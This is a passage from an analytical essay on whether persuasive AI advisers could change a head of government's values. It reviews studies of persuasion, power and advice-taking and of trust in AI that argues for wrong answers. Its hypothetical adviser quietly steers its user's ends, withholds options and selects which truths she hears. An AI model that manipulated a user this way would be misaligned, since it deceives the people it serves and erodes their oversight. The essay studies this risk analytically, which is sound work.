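The chatbot's arguments may not explain all of the change. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and people who discuss any case for five minutes might move that way by themselves because they notice points in favour of the other side. Participants who talked about pets did not discuss a case, so they had no chance to do this. The researchers could have separated these explanations by having the chatbot argue for even more strictness with half of the strict raters.

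The evidence that the change lasted is also weaker than the title suggests. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when people repeat them, so the researchers checked for this in the control group, which had neutral chats. They saw no such movement at first, but over the next two weeks control ratings that had started above 5 fell without any persuasion. Ratings that the chatbot had already lowered hardly changed, so the gap between the two groups narrowed.

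Teng and colleagues measured judgements of eight particular cases, though they write that they shifted "core moral values". They chose the cases from a set of 80 because other people had rated them moderately immoral, with moderate confidence. The cases included a man loudly telling his wife that her dinner tastes awful and a player who passes the ball only to his friends, and few people's core values are at stake in either.

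The chatbot's instructions also suggest that the participants' values stayed the same. It was supposed to lower a rating by raising points such as the person's motives, the pressure they were under and what they did not know, and to increase one by mentioning foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives. A participant who came to suspect that the manager was under pressure may have changed her mind about this manager while disliking favouritism as much as ever. A change in her values should also affect how she judges cases she had not discussed and what she does when acting on those values requires a sacrifice, but the researchers tested neither.

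### Moral advice without reasons

If people change their moral judgements because of the reasons they hear, advice with good reasons should change them more than advice with no reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, but then finds it could sell for $300 online.

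In the main experiment, 663 people in Britain judged a dilemma, tried an AI system on other problems, and then saw it recommend the selfish option. One group also saw sensible reasons, such as what the extra money could pay for. A second group saw only the recommendation and a neutral description of the situation. A third group saw absurd reasons, including the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

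The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. The researchers detected no difference between this effect and that of advice with sensible reasons. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way.

The published averages imply that advice with sensible reasons moved people by about 10 points, so the reasons may have had a small effect that the experiment could not detect. The reasons were also very obvious, since someone advised to take the higher price hardly needs to be told why $100 is useful. The laptop story already contains almost everything relevant. This may be why information seemed to matter so much more in political conversations with AI, where people often did not know the facts.

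Landes and colleagues also found that trust made little difference. People were just as persuaded by advice labelled as ChatGPT's as by the same advice labelled as a philosopher's, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable. In another experiment, some participants first saw the AI system give terrible advice, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone who asked about lazy teammates. These participants rated the system very poorly, but its later moral advice persuaded them about as much as everyone else. The researchers conclude that people check whether a piece of advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

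Someone can defer to the adviser about the laptop without changing her values. She may care about money and promises as much as before, and take the adviser's word on which matters more here. The researchers suspect that such effects fade quickly.

The experiment also differs from the river case because the researchers asked participants what should be done, and the head of government has not asked her adviser that. But she may be used to following its advice on ports and tariffs. If it recommends leaving the farmers a third of the water, she may follow that advice too, without caring about the farmers any more than before.

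### Changing values and changing behaviour

Milton Rokeach, an American social psychologist, tried to change values directly. In experiments described in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), students at Michigan State University ranked 18 values, including freedom and equality, by importance. Rokeach then showed some of them that earlier students had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh, and suggested that students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them that supporters of civil rights demonstrations ranked equality higher, and invited them to compare their own answers.

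More than a year later, these students still ranked equality higher than they had before. They were also more likely than a control group to respond to a letter inviting them to join the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation.

This comes closer to a change in final values than Teng's results do, because the students were ranking general values and the letter seemed to have nothing to do with the experiment. But the students may not have started valuing anything new. They probably already cared about equality to some extent and disliked the thought of being selfish. A student who was happy to care only about his own freedom would have had no reason to feel uncomfortable about Rokeach's comparison, and the head of government may be like that student.

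In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) measured both the opinions and the eating habits of 730 students in philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. The students read a short article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms, then discussed it in small groups. About half of the groups also watched an 11-minute film with footage from such farms. The share of students who agreed that eating this meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent.

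The researchers had food receipts for only 113 of these students. Meat made up 30 per cent of their purchases before the class and 23 per cent afterwards. In a comparison group of students who had not taken the class, meat's share stayed at just over 30 per cent.

The receipts covered about two months after the class, so they show that the change outlasted the discussion, but not that it was permanent. In a similar study, Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and health. Meat fell from 58 to 54 per cent of their purchases, then slowly returned to about its earlier level over the academic year. The effect of AI conversations on charitable giving also disappeared within five months.

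The link between students' opinions and their purchases was weak. Meat made up 20 per cent of purchases by students who called it unethical and 26 per cent by those who did not. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust had previously found that professional ethicists behaved no better than other professors on a wide range of measures, including giving to charity and stealing library books. These results fit MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestion that people can accept a moral conclusion without doing much about it.

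Other students may also have influenced some of the behaviour. At the end of each discussion, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and the share who pledged ranged from 5 per cent in one group to 79 per cent in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. An adviser talking privately with a head of government could not rely on such encouragement.

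The class may not have given anyone a new final value either. Most of the students probably already disliked cruelty to animals, and the article connected that dislike to what happens on farms. Students who did not mind animals suffering would be the best comparison for the head of government, but the researchers did not study them separately.

### Four routes to a final value

An argument can sometimes change a value by correcting a factual belief that it rests on. Suppose the head of government despises the people downstream because she thinks they poisoned a reservoir when she was a child. If the adviser proves that a factory on her own side of the border caused the poisoning, she may stop despising them. AI is well suited to this because it can find and explain evidence quickly. But correcting her beliefs will not help if her indifference doesn't rest on any. It may also fail if she believed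 the story because she already despised them, since she could find something else to blame them for.

The adviser could instead point out an inconsistency. Perhaps she once complained at the United Nations that a country upstream had no right to dam the same river. The adviser can show her that this conflicts with her treaty, but logic does not determine which position she should give up. She could decide that the upstream country was within its rights after all, or look for a difference between the two cases. A superhuman adviser might refute every difference she proposed, but she could still admit the inconsistency and not mind.

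The adviser could also appeal to something else she values, as Williams's account recommends. She may belong to a religion that commands kindness to strangers, or want her daughter to think well of her. At first she would help the farmers only for the sake of her religion or her daughter, and she might stop if her daughter stopped caring about them. But John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people who at first want money for what it buys may come to want it for itself. After years of making sure that the farmers had water, she might likewise come to care about them for their own sake. The adviser's argument would have started this change, but habit would have caused most of it.

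Vivid experience may create a concern that no argument can. In the study of meat ethics, the film made no detectable difference to students' opinions. But meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent of purchases among those who saw it, and from 30 to 25 per cent among those who only read and discussed the article. There were too few receipts to be sure that the film caused the difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if seeing something affects what people want more than what they say.

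The adviser could show the head of government a video of a well running dry, or suggest that she spend a day in one of the villages. The kind of conversion that McDowell describes might well begin this way. But she could refuse to go, or look away, as some students did by closing their eyes during the film. If the visit upset her, she might avoid such villages afterwards. She might also come to care about the families she had met but remain indifferent to those in the next valley. And a minister who wanted to keep the water could take her to see a dried-up farm in her own country.

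## Whether power and a purely practical interest protect the listener

A head of government can refuse to visit a dry village or to have a conversation. This freedom and her purely practical interest in the treaty could protect her from influence in three ways, though under the argument's third premise they leave her about as open to it as anyone else. She might never hear the case for caring about the farmers. She might hear it and give it little weight. Or she might treat everything the adviser says as information about how to win the water, without changing what she wants.

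Power could provide the first two kinds of protection, because powerful people can send advisers away and tend to be sure of themselves. The third kind would have to come from the listener's practical interest.

### Not hearing the argument

Powerful people ignore much of what others send them, even when it would be useful. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Despite extensive outreach, only 11 per cent opened it. Those who did were no better at estimating what their constituents thought.

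Brazilian mayors were much more interested in what researchers had to tell them. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued large studies more than small ones, and changed their beliefs in response to the findings. In the second, the researchers told some mayors that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made those mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

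A mayor who sends reminder letters presumably wanted the tax money already, so the research changed the mayor's opinion about how to collect it. Hjort and colleagues neither tried to change what the mayors cared about nor measured it. Their results show that people in office can act on what they hear, but not that anyone can change a mayor's final values.

The head of government is more like the mayors than the legislators, because she starts the conversation with her adviser to get help with a problem. If the adviser can connect the farmers to that problem, she loses much of the protection she would have against a stranger's speech about them. She can still end the conversation or tell the adviser to keep to the subject.

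### Giving advice little weight

Psychologists have a simple way to measure how much people listen. Someone estimates a number, sees another person's estimate, and may then revise her own. The weight she gives to the advice is the share of the distance she moves towards it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose she first thinks the farmers need 100 million cubic metres of water a year. The adviser says 200 million, and she settles on 120 million. She has moved a fifth of the way towards the adviser's figure, so her weight on advice is 0.2. Two people who know equally little would do best to average their estimates, which means a weight of 0.5, but most people stay closer to their own first guess.

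*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, a 2011 paper by See, Morrison and colleagues, found that people with more power stay even closer to their own judgments. In its third study, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power over others, some wrote about a time when they lacked it, and a control group wrote about recent meals. Everyone then saw another person's estimates, which were in fact correct to the nearest dollar, and could revise their own. Those who had written about having power gave this advice the least weight. They were also more confident in their first estimates, although these were no more accurate than other people's.

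In the fourth study, 126 students estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities, using advice of varying quality from earlier participants. The final estimates of those who had written about having power were wrong by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for those who had written about lacking it. The paper's title refers to an effect on accuracy, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9 per cent of the time.

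Only the first study measured power in real jobs. In it, 208 people about to start business school rated how much power they had at work, including whether they could hire, fire and set pay. An average of four colleagues per person then rated how much that person took other people's opinions into account. More powerful people scored slightly lower (a standardised coefficient of −0.12, where −1 would be about as strong as possible). The relationship was too small to detect until the researchers adjusted for other things, such as how good a leader the colleagues thought the person was. The participants were 28 years old on average and typically managed about seven people, so the study is weak evidence about presidents.

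In *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) found far larger effects with the same kind of writing task. The table shows the average weight given to advice in the three experiments that allow a direct comparison.

| Experiment | Task | Wrote about having power | Control | Wrote about lacking power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues, third study | Coins in jars | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
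| See and colleagues, fourth study | Tuition fees | 0.19 | – | 0.25 |
| Tost and colleagues, second experiment | Coins in jars | 0.14 | – | 0.63 |

In another of their experiments, 199 students learned that their adviser had been either among the best 5 per cent of earlier participants or average. Students who had written about lacking power ignored the best advisers completely in 7 per cent of their judgements. Students who had written about having power ignored them in 56 per cent, about as often as they ignored average advisers. They also felt more competitive, which Tost and colleagues attribute to the threat an expert poses to a powerful person's standing.

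In the last experiment, all 202 participants wrote about having power. The half who expected to compete with their adviser in a later task ignored expert advice in 39 per cent of their judgements, compared with 15 per cent for the half who expected to cooperate.

If this is right, consulting an AI adviser only on practical matters could weaken the protection that power gives. A minister who knows more than the head of government may want to replace her. An AI adviser cannot stand for election, and when she asks it only how to get what she wants, it is plainly serving her goals. She may therefore listen to it with a trust she would never give a clever colleague.

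The estimates from See and colleagues are safer to rely on than those from these four experiments. The same few minutes of writing had surprisingly different effects in the two papers' experiments with coins. Also, a Harvard University investigation concluded that Francesca Gino, the second author, had committed misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a project that asked Gino's colleagues where the data in their joint papers came from, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. The project did not check the answers, and it does not suggest that anything is wrong with these data.

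Power and a purely practical interest would not protect her much. In the third study, people who felt powerful put about 71 per cent as much weight on advice as the control group did (0.188 ÷ 0.264). If power reduced persuasion on political questions by the same proportion, the average attitude shift produced by AI would fall from 13.9 points to about 9.9. That is still more than the 7.9 points by which champion debaters shifted ordinary people. Applying the difference that Tost and colleagues found between powerful and powerless people would instead reduce AI's effect to only about 3 points.

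Both figures are rough, because guessing the value of coins is a very different task from judging a treaty. See and colleagues point out that estimates, unlike attitudes, have right answers, so people may have different motives for changing one than for changing the other. Someone who wants to win money by guessing well has a reason to listen even to an adviser she dislikes.

### Feeling powerful before and after an argument

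The effect of power may also depend on when a person feels it. *Power and Persuasion* (2017), a research review, describes several experiments that Pablo Briñol, Richard Petty and colleagues published in 2007. In one, participants first played a manager or a subordinate and then read either strong or weak arguments for a new mobile phone. The quality of the arguments made less difference to the managers than to the subordinates, which suggests that the managers had read less carefully.

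Briñol and colleagues also had participants read and think about the arguments first, and only then remember a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them. Those who remembered having power were more confident in the thoughts they had just had. They liked the phone more than the other participants did if the arguments were strong, and less if the arguments were weak. So when the arguments were strong, feeling powerful increased persuasion if it came after the arguments but reduced it if it came before.

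The researchers think this happens because power makes people trust whatever is on their minds. Before people read a message, they have only their old opinion in mind, so power makes them see little need to read closely. Afterwards they have new thoughts, and power makes them surer of those.

A head of government feels powerful both before and after she talks to her adviser. She may skim its first message about the farmers because she already knows what she thinks of them. But if one point makes her stop and think, and she then chairs a cabinet meeting where everyone stands when she enters, she might leave more convinced of the point than a less powerful person would be. In the experiments, feeling powerful afterwards had this effect only on people who had thought carefully about the arguments, so the adviser would first have to get her to think about them that carefully.

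Her practical interest could help the adviser. *Power and Persuasion* mentions a study by Min and Kim (2013) in which powerful people with a goal of processing information did so more thoroughly than powerless people. Negotiating a treaty gives her such a goal. She will read a harvest forecast closely if the talks depend on it, although she might not finish an essay on justice.

The review also suggests which arguments an adviser would choose. Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky (2016) found that arguments about competence were more persuasive to people who felt powerful, and arguments about warmth to people who felt powerless. The adviser might therefore have more success describing capable leaders who shared rivers than appealing to her kindness. That could produce a better treaty, but admiring competent leaders may not make her care about farmers.

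### How well these experiments have replicated

Most of this evidence comes from people who spent a few minutes remembering or acting out having power, and other researchers have often failed to repeat the effects of such exercises. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online record of replications, reports that a large collaborative project found no evidence for a well-known claim that power makes people worse at taking others' perspectives. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) tested the same claim with three groups. The results leaned in the predicted direction in only one group, and the combined result was compatible with no effect.

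The results are similar for other outcomes. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, tried to replicate an earlier finding that feeling powerful improves people's golf. Across 603 participants, the effect on motor skill was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and may have been zero. A 2025 replication recorded in FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns* compared 136 people in a powerful condition with 129 in a powerless one and found no significant difference.

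One failed replication bears more directly on the theory that power makes people trust their own thoughts. Briñol, Petty and a colleague reported that power makes people slower to decide when their thoughts conflict, because it strengthens the thoughts on both sides. FORRT's *From Power to Inaction* lists a student project that did not find this pattern. One student project isn't much evidence against a theory that several experiments support, but most of those experiments come from a small group of researchers who often work together.

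Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, tested a possible reason for such failures. Someone who has just written an essay about having power can often guess what the researchers expect, and may act accordingly. In an online study with 1,632 people, they compared this exercise with giving participants a small amount of real power by letting them decide how to divide lottery tickets among five others. More people guessed the hypothesis after the writing exercise. Power slightly increased the risks people said they would take, but had no significant effect on their choices when real money was at stake.

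The studies of advice might have this problem too. Someone who has just described being in charge may think that a confident leader should stick to her first estimate. But participants in all four experiments by Tost and colleagues could earn money for accurate estimates, so ignoring good advice was likely to reduce their earnings.

Many experiments on power also cannot show whether high or low power caused the difference they found. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies and found that 64 per cent compared people with high and low power without a control group. In such studies, the two groups might differ only because feeling powerless makes people unusually ready to listen. The third study by See and colleagues did include a control group, which behaved much like the people who felt powerless, so feeling powerful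 seems to have caused most of the difference.

Galinsky, who helped introduce the writing exercise, has defended it with other researchers. In four experiments, they found that its effects were weaker, or even reversed, when people had trouble remembering a time when they had power. This might explain some of the failed replications. It would also mean that the effect depends on how easily people can recall such a time, which a head of government could do without difficulty.

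None of these replications measured how people take advice, so they do not refute See and colleagues' findings. But they make it risky to infer how a president takes advice from how a student estimates tuition fees after a five-minute writing task.

### Comparing leaders with everyone else

A more direct approach is to run the same experiment on powerful people and members of the public. Joshua Kertzer (2022) collected such pairs of experiments in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*. Political elites and the public responded significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons, and about eight would be expected by chance alone. Kertzer also found that when elites and the public disagree on foreign policy, much of the gap comes from elites' demographic makeup, such as their level of education, and less from their expertise.

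This is evidence against the idea that powerful people respond differently from everyone else. But elites are hard to recruit, and a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Elites may well have responded more weakly in some of the 143 comparisons that found no significant difference. Most of the experiments also measured reactions to a short description of a situation, such as a foreign crisis. Elites could react like everyone else to a paragraph about a crisis and still resist a long argument about their own values.

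The elites in such studies are also mostly people like legislators, officials and advisers. A head of government has usually defended her views in public for decades and has outlasted rivals who tried to change them. No published experiment has tested the most capable AI systems on heads of government, so any estimate of how these leaders would respond has to start from evidence about other people.

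A powerful person's confidence and experience may matter more than her office. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, has run long exchanges between confident people who disagreed. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 forecasters and experts estimated the chance of various catastrophes, tried to persuade each other, and could revise their estimates over several months. The forecasters and the experts hardly converged in their views on AI.

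The institute then ran a smaller exchange, which it described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Twenty-two people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, spent eight weeks reading and discussing the subject. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Neither side moved far towards the other. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent.

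The sceptics took pride in changing their minds when the evidence changed, and they spent far longer on the question than anyone in the AI persuasion experiments spent on British policy. Their resistance suggests that the shifts in those experiments were large partly because participants had thought little about the subject. Someone who has already heard the main arguments has less to learn from another list of them. If the head of government has spent years defending her country's claim to the river, she may be more like the sceptics than like an online volunteer.

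The comparison could understate or overstate the adviser's power to persuade. The persuaders were human, and their opponents were trying just as hard to persuade them. A superhuman adviser might find a consideration that the 11 worried people missed. But the participants disagreed about a matter of fact and all wanted to be right about it, while the head of government shares no such aim with someone who wants her to care about the farmers. She may also have thought very little about the farmers, and her experience would protect her indifference to them less than it would protect her view of the river.

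### How a question about means raises questions about ends

A powerful person might trust the adviser completely and still keep her ends. As far as anyone knows, the Brazilian mayors did. A purely practical interest would protect her well if she could ask about means without discussing ends at all, but in practice this is hard.

The philosopher David Wiggins explained why in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975–76). People often begin with only a vague description of what they want, such as an interesting evening or a good life. Before they can look for a way to get it, they have to decide what would count as getting it, and that decision is partly about ends. A thermostat can work towards a temperature that someone else has set because the target is exact, but "a treaty that lets us keep most of the water" leaves much undecided.

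Suppose the head of government types that request to her adviser. The adviser first has to know what she means by "most". Say the river carries 10 cubic kilometres of water in a normal year and 6 in a drought. A treaty could give her country 70 per cent of the flow, which is 7 cubic kilometres in a normal year and 4.2 in a drought, or it could give her country a fixed 6 a year, which would leave the neighbour 4 in a normal year and nothing in a drought.

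Both treaties let her keep most of the water, so the adviser has to ask what the water is for. If she wants a figure for her election posters, 70 per cent sounds better. If she wants to protect her cotton growers from droughts, she should choose the fixed amount. She may answer that the water is for the growers. The adviser can then ask whether she wants them to grow cotton or to earn a living, because there may be cheaper ways to support their incomes than giving them river water. She asked only about a treaty and has not yet changed any of her ends, but she is now discussing which of them matter most to her.

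Next the adviser needs to know how far ahead to plan. A harsh treaty might hold until she leaves office and then collapse. Facts about the river don't determine how much she should care about the country after that. The adviser could assume, without telling her, that she cares about the next 30 years, but this too would be a decision about her ends, and she might not notice it.

The adviser then has to choose which treaties to show her. Nobody can read every possible treaty, so it might show her four. One of them could have her country pay for better irrigation downstream, so that the farmers there need less water and their government gives up more of it. To explain this treaty, the adviser has to explain how the farmers live and what they grow. It could avoid the subject by leaving the treaty out, but if the treaty is the cheapest way to get the water, that would be bad advice by her own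 standards.

She has said that side effects count only where they affect the talks, but harm to the farmers affects the talks a great deal. Families who lose a harvest may protest, move to the capital or vote for a party that wants to bomb the dam. An adviser that forecasts the neighbour's next move has to say how many families will lose a harvest, in which month, and what they will do then. This forecast contains much of what someone would tell her to arouse her sympathy, though she can study it purely as strategy and feel nothing for the families.

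Ranking the drafts requires her to weigh her goals against each other. Suppose one draft would give her 70 per cent of the water but has a 20 per cent chance of ending the talks with no treaty. Another would give her 62 per cent and has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If having no treaty is worth nothing to her, the first draft is worth 56 per cent of the water on average (0.8 × 70) and the second about 59 per cent (0.95 × 62), so the second is better if she cares only about water. If she also wants to be remembered for a triumph, she may prefer the first. The adviser cannot rank the drafts until it knows how much water she would give up for a triumph.

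Sometimes two drafts will be equally good for her. Both might give her 62 per cent and have the same chance of success, but one releases the farmers' share when they sow and the other releases it in winter, when they can't use it. The adviser has to put one of them first. It could choose at random, quietly pick the one that helps the farmers, or ask her. She would lose nothing by choosing the sowing season, so that choice would be weak evidence that she cared about the farmers. But she would have made a decision for their benefit, and the adviser could mention it the next time the farmers came up.

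A busy leader would probably answer most of these questions briefly: the water is for cotton, she cares about the next 10 years, and it doesn't matter to her when the farmers get their share. The adviser has to accept such answers to remain useful, and she need not think about them again. But she has now said things about her ends that she may never have said before, and an adviser that wanted to change those ends would know where to start.

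Finally, she asks for a speech to give at the signing. She can't tell the neighbour's parliament that she has beaten them, so the adviser has to find a reason for the treaty that she can state in public. It might suggest that no village on the river should go without drinking water. She may read this out without believing it. The next dry summer, a journalist asks her about a village where the wells have failed, and she asks the adviser how to reply.

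## When a listener has reason to distrust a convincing argument

A sentence of regret would be enough to answer the journalist's question about the dry village. But suppose the adviser adds a page on why the villagers deserve the water, and the head of government finishes it convinced. Her conviction would normally be some evidence that the argument is sound, because sound arguments convince people more often than unsound ones do. If the adviser could convince her of almost anything, it may be very weak evidence.

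### How much being convinced should count

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. Here it compares how often a speaker would convince her of a claim if it were true with how often the same speaker would convince her if it were false:

likelihood ratio = P(convinced if true) ÷ P(convinced if false)

Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, she should multiply her odds by this ratio. If she gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that her treaty would wrong the farmers, her odds are 3 to 7. A human counsellor would convince her with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. The ratio is 3, so her odds become 9 to 7 and her probability rises to 0.56. A superhuman adviser would convince her with probability 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.90 if it were false. That ratio is about 1.06, so her probability should rise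 only to 0.31. The adviser's success is weak evidence because it would be almost as likely to convince her if the claim were false.

These numbers are invented, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured real ones in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5. The table applies the success rates from that experiment's final round to someone who starts at 0.3.

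| Speaker | Convinces if true | Convinces if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human counsellor (invented) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Superhuman adviser (invented) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.31 |
| Human participants | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 1.24 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 was more persuasive than the humans, but being convinced by it was weaker evidence that an answer was true than being convinced by a human. The experiment was too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference in evidence. The first experiment ended with a question that the participant felt unsure about. On that question, an earlier model won people over to 76 per cent of true answers and 82 per cent of false ones, so being convinced by it was no evidence that an answer was true.

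Human speakers may be more informative partly because they argue badly for things they don't believe. In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded only 26 per cent of the time when they defended a false answer they had rejected themselves. AI systems may also be less persuasive when they argue against their beliefs. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this pattern, but it also reports that arguments against a model's beliefs tended to get higher ratings for quality in side-by-side comparisons, so a listener who used quality to judge what a model believes would often be misled.

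The calculation changes if the adviser doesn't argue for everything. Suppose it would make the farmers' case with probability 0.9 if the case were right and 0.1 if it were wrong, and is as persuasive as before whenever it tries. The chance that it both argues and convinces is then 0.855 if the claim is true and 0.09 if it is false, a ratio of 9.5, and her probability should rise to 0.80. Almost all of this rise comes from the adviser's choice to speak, since a one-line statement of its view should already have moved her to 0.79. Great persuasive skill therefore doesn't weaken the evidence from an honest adviser, but it adds very little to it.

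She would therefore need to know whether the adviser is honest, and people seem to learn this only when they are told the correct answers. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI finally argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt sure of. Among people who had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation, it succeeded 67 per cent of the time if it had always been right before and 21 per cent if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The head of government will find out whether the adviser's harvest forecast was right, but she will never get such feedback on its advice about what she owes the farmers.

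### Undercutting defeat and learned helplessness

In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, Ari Deller (2026) argues that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and that problems in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. If both premises are true, Deller concludes, highly persuasive AI arguments will undermine our warrant for beliefs we form through argument.

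A reason to distrust a convincing argument would work by undercutting defeat, which removes the support a piece of evidence gave without showing the conclusion to be false. Someone who sees a red-looking vase and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it has lost her reason to think the vase is red, though it may still be red. The head of government who learns what her adviser can do is in a similar position. Her treaty may well be unjust, but she can't conclude this from finding the page convincing.

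Deller expects the defeat to be pervasive. It could spread because a minister's speech, a newspaper column or a bishop's letter might each have begun as a request to an AI system. A listener who can't tell which did has some reason to discount them all.

Deller also warns that such systems will intensify motivated reasoning, the habit of looking for support for what one wants to believe. A head of government can ask for the best case for keeping the water and get one better than any lawyer could write. By the likelihood ratio, that case deserves as little credit as the case for the farmers. But she will probably distrust only the case she dislikes, which would protect her existing opinions whether or not they were right.

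Some people already discount convincing arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2013) describes a friend who complained that he couldn't hire people with the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they accept a conclusion once they hear a valid argument for it. Alexander thinks lacking this skill is often sensible. He had read unorthodox histories of the ancient world, including those of Immanuel Velikovsky, who explained old myths by near-collisions between planets. Each book convinced him, then its critics did, then the replies to the critics. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, so he should ignore how convincing they were and believe the archaeologists.

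This is the likelihood ratio argument with a ratio of 1. Alexander applies it mainly to fields he knows little about, and he grants that people without this helplessness are useful because they notice when something everybody accepts is wrong. An eighteenth-century minister who supported the slave trade and discounted every clever argument would have gone on supporting it.

The policy is also harder to apply to the farmers than to Velikovsky. Alexander could defer to archaeologists, but the head of government has no comparable experts whose view of her duties she would accept. She can only keep her earlier opinion, which a father or a party may have talked her into when she was twenty.

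### Checking the steps

A listener who has reason to distrust her own conviction can still check the argument itself. If every premise is true and every step follows, the conclusion is true, regardless of who wrote the argument or how well. Computers now check long mathematical proofs line by line, and the author's eloquence doesn't affect the result.

Checking an argument helps because it makes a false conclusion less likely to convince the listener. Suppose that any argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one bad step, that the head of government catches a bad step with probability 0.8, and that she never rejects a good one. The adviser's chance of convincing her of a falsehood then drops from 0.90 to 0.18. If an argument survives her check, her probability that its conclusion is true should rise from 0.3 to 0.69. But a superhuman adviser trying to mislead her would choose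 the flaw she was least likely to notice. If she would catch that flaw only a tenth of the time, her probability should rise to just 0.33, so checking would help her very little.

The experiments suggest that people can check arguments on subjects they know something about. On questions where participants in the third experiment felt confident and got no feedback, the AI talked them into 81 per cent of true answers and 48 per cent of false ones over the first four rounds. When the AI gave an answer without arguing for it, people had nothing to test, and they accepted true answers no more often than false ones (25 and 32 per cent). On questions that people felt unsure about, Jones and colleagues found that the AI's arguments gave true answers no such advantage.

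Another advantage of factual premises is that she can check them without relying on her own judgement of the argument. If the adviser claims that the village wells depend on the river, she can send an engineer to measure the water table. The engineer might be wrong, but the adviser's prose won't have affected the instruments.

A moral argument may be easier to follow than one about groundwater. "This town sheltered our refugees, and people should repay such debts" has two premises, and a mistake would be hard to hide between them and the conclusion. But while the listener could send an engineer to check a claim about groundwater, she can test the second premise only against other moral judgements, for instance by asking whether she would expect repayment if the roles were reversed. The adviser can influence those judgements too, by choosing which cases she considers and in what order.

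Checking can still help with moral premises. She may have held some of her judgements firmly since long before she started using the adviser, and she should probably reject a premise that conflicts with all of them. But checking is weakest on questions where she has few firm judgements, such as how much a stranger's harvest should count against a citizen's convenience, and the arguments most likely to change her values are about questions of this kind.

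If there are no moral truths, "convinced if true" has no meaning, so the ratio has to be defined differently. She could instead ask how much more often the adviser would convince her of values she would accept after careful thought, under conditions she approves of, than of values she wouldn't accept. An adviser that could convince her of anything would do badly by this measure too.

### What selective truth can do to a rational listener

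An adviser can persuade someone without lying or reasoning badly. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, Robin McKenna considers some fears about persuasive AI overblown, partly because research had suggested that AI was only about as persuasive as humans in many contexts. The 2026 experiments with champion debaters have made that reason out of date. But McKenna's main worry still applies, which is that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the stock of arguments people use to discuss moral and political questions. A single adviser might similarly decide which true things the head of government hears.

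*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far such selection can go. The listener is a judge who reasons perfectly and wants only to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He designs the investigation, choosing which tests to order and whom to question, but the law obliges him to report the full result. The judge knows how he designed it.

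If the prosecutor ran a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty. He does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it clears 40, all of them innocent, and implicates 60, of whom 30 are guilty. Each of those 60 is exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent.

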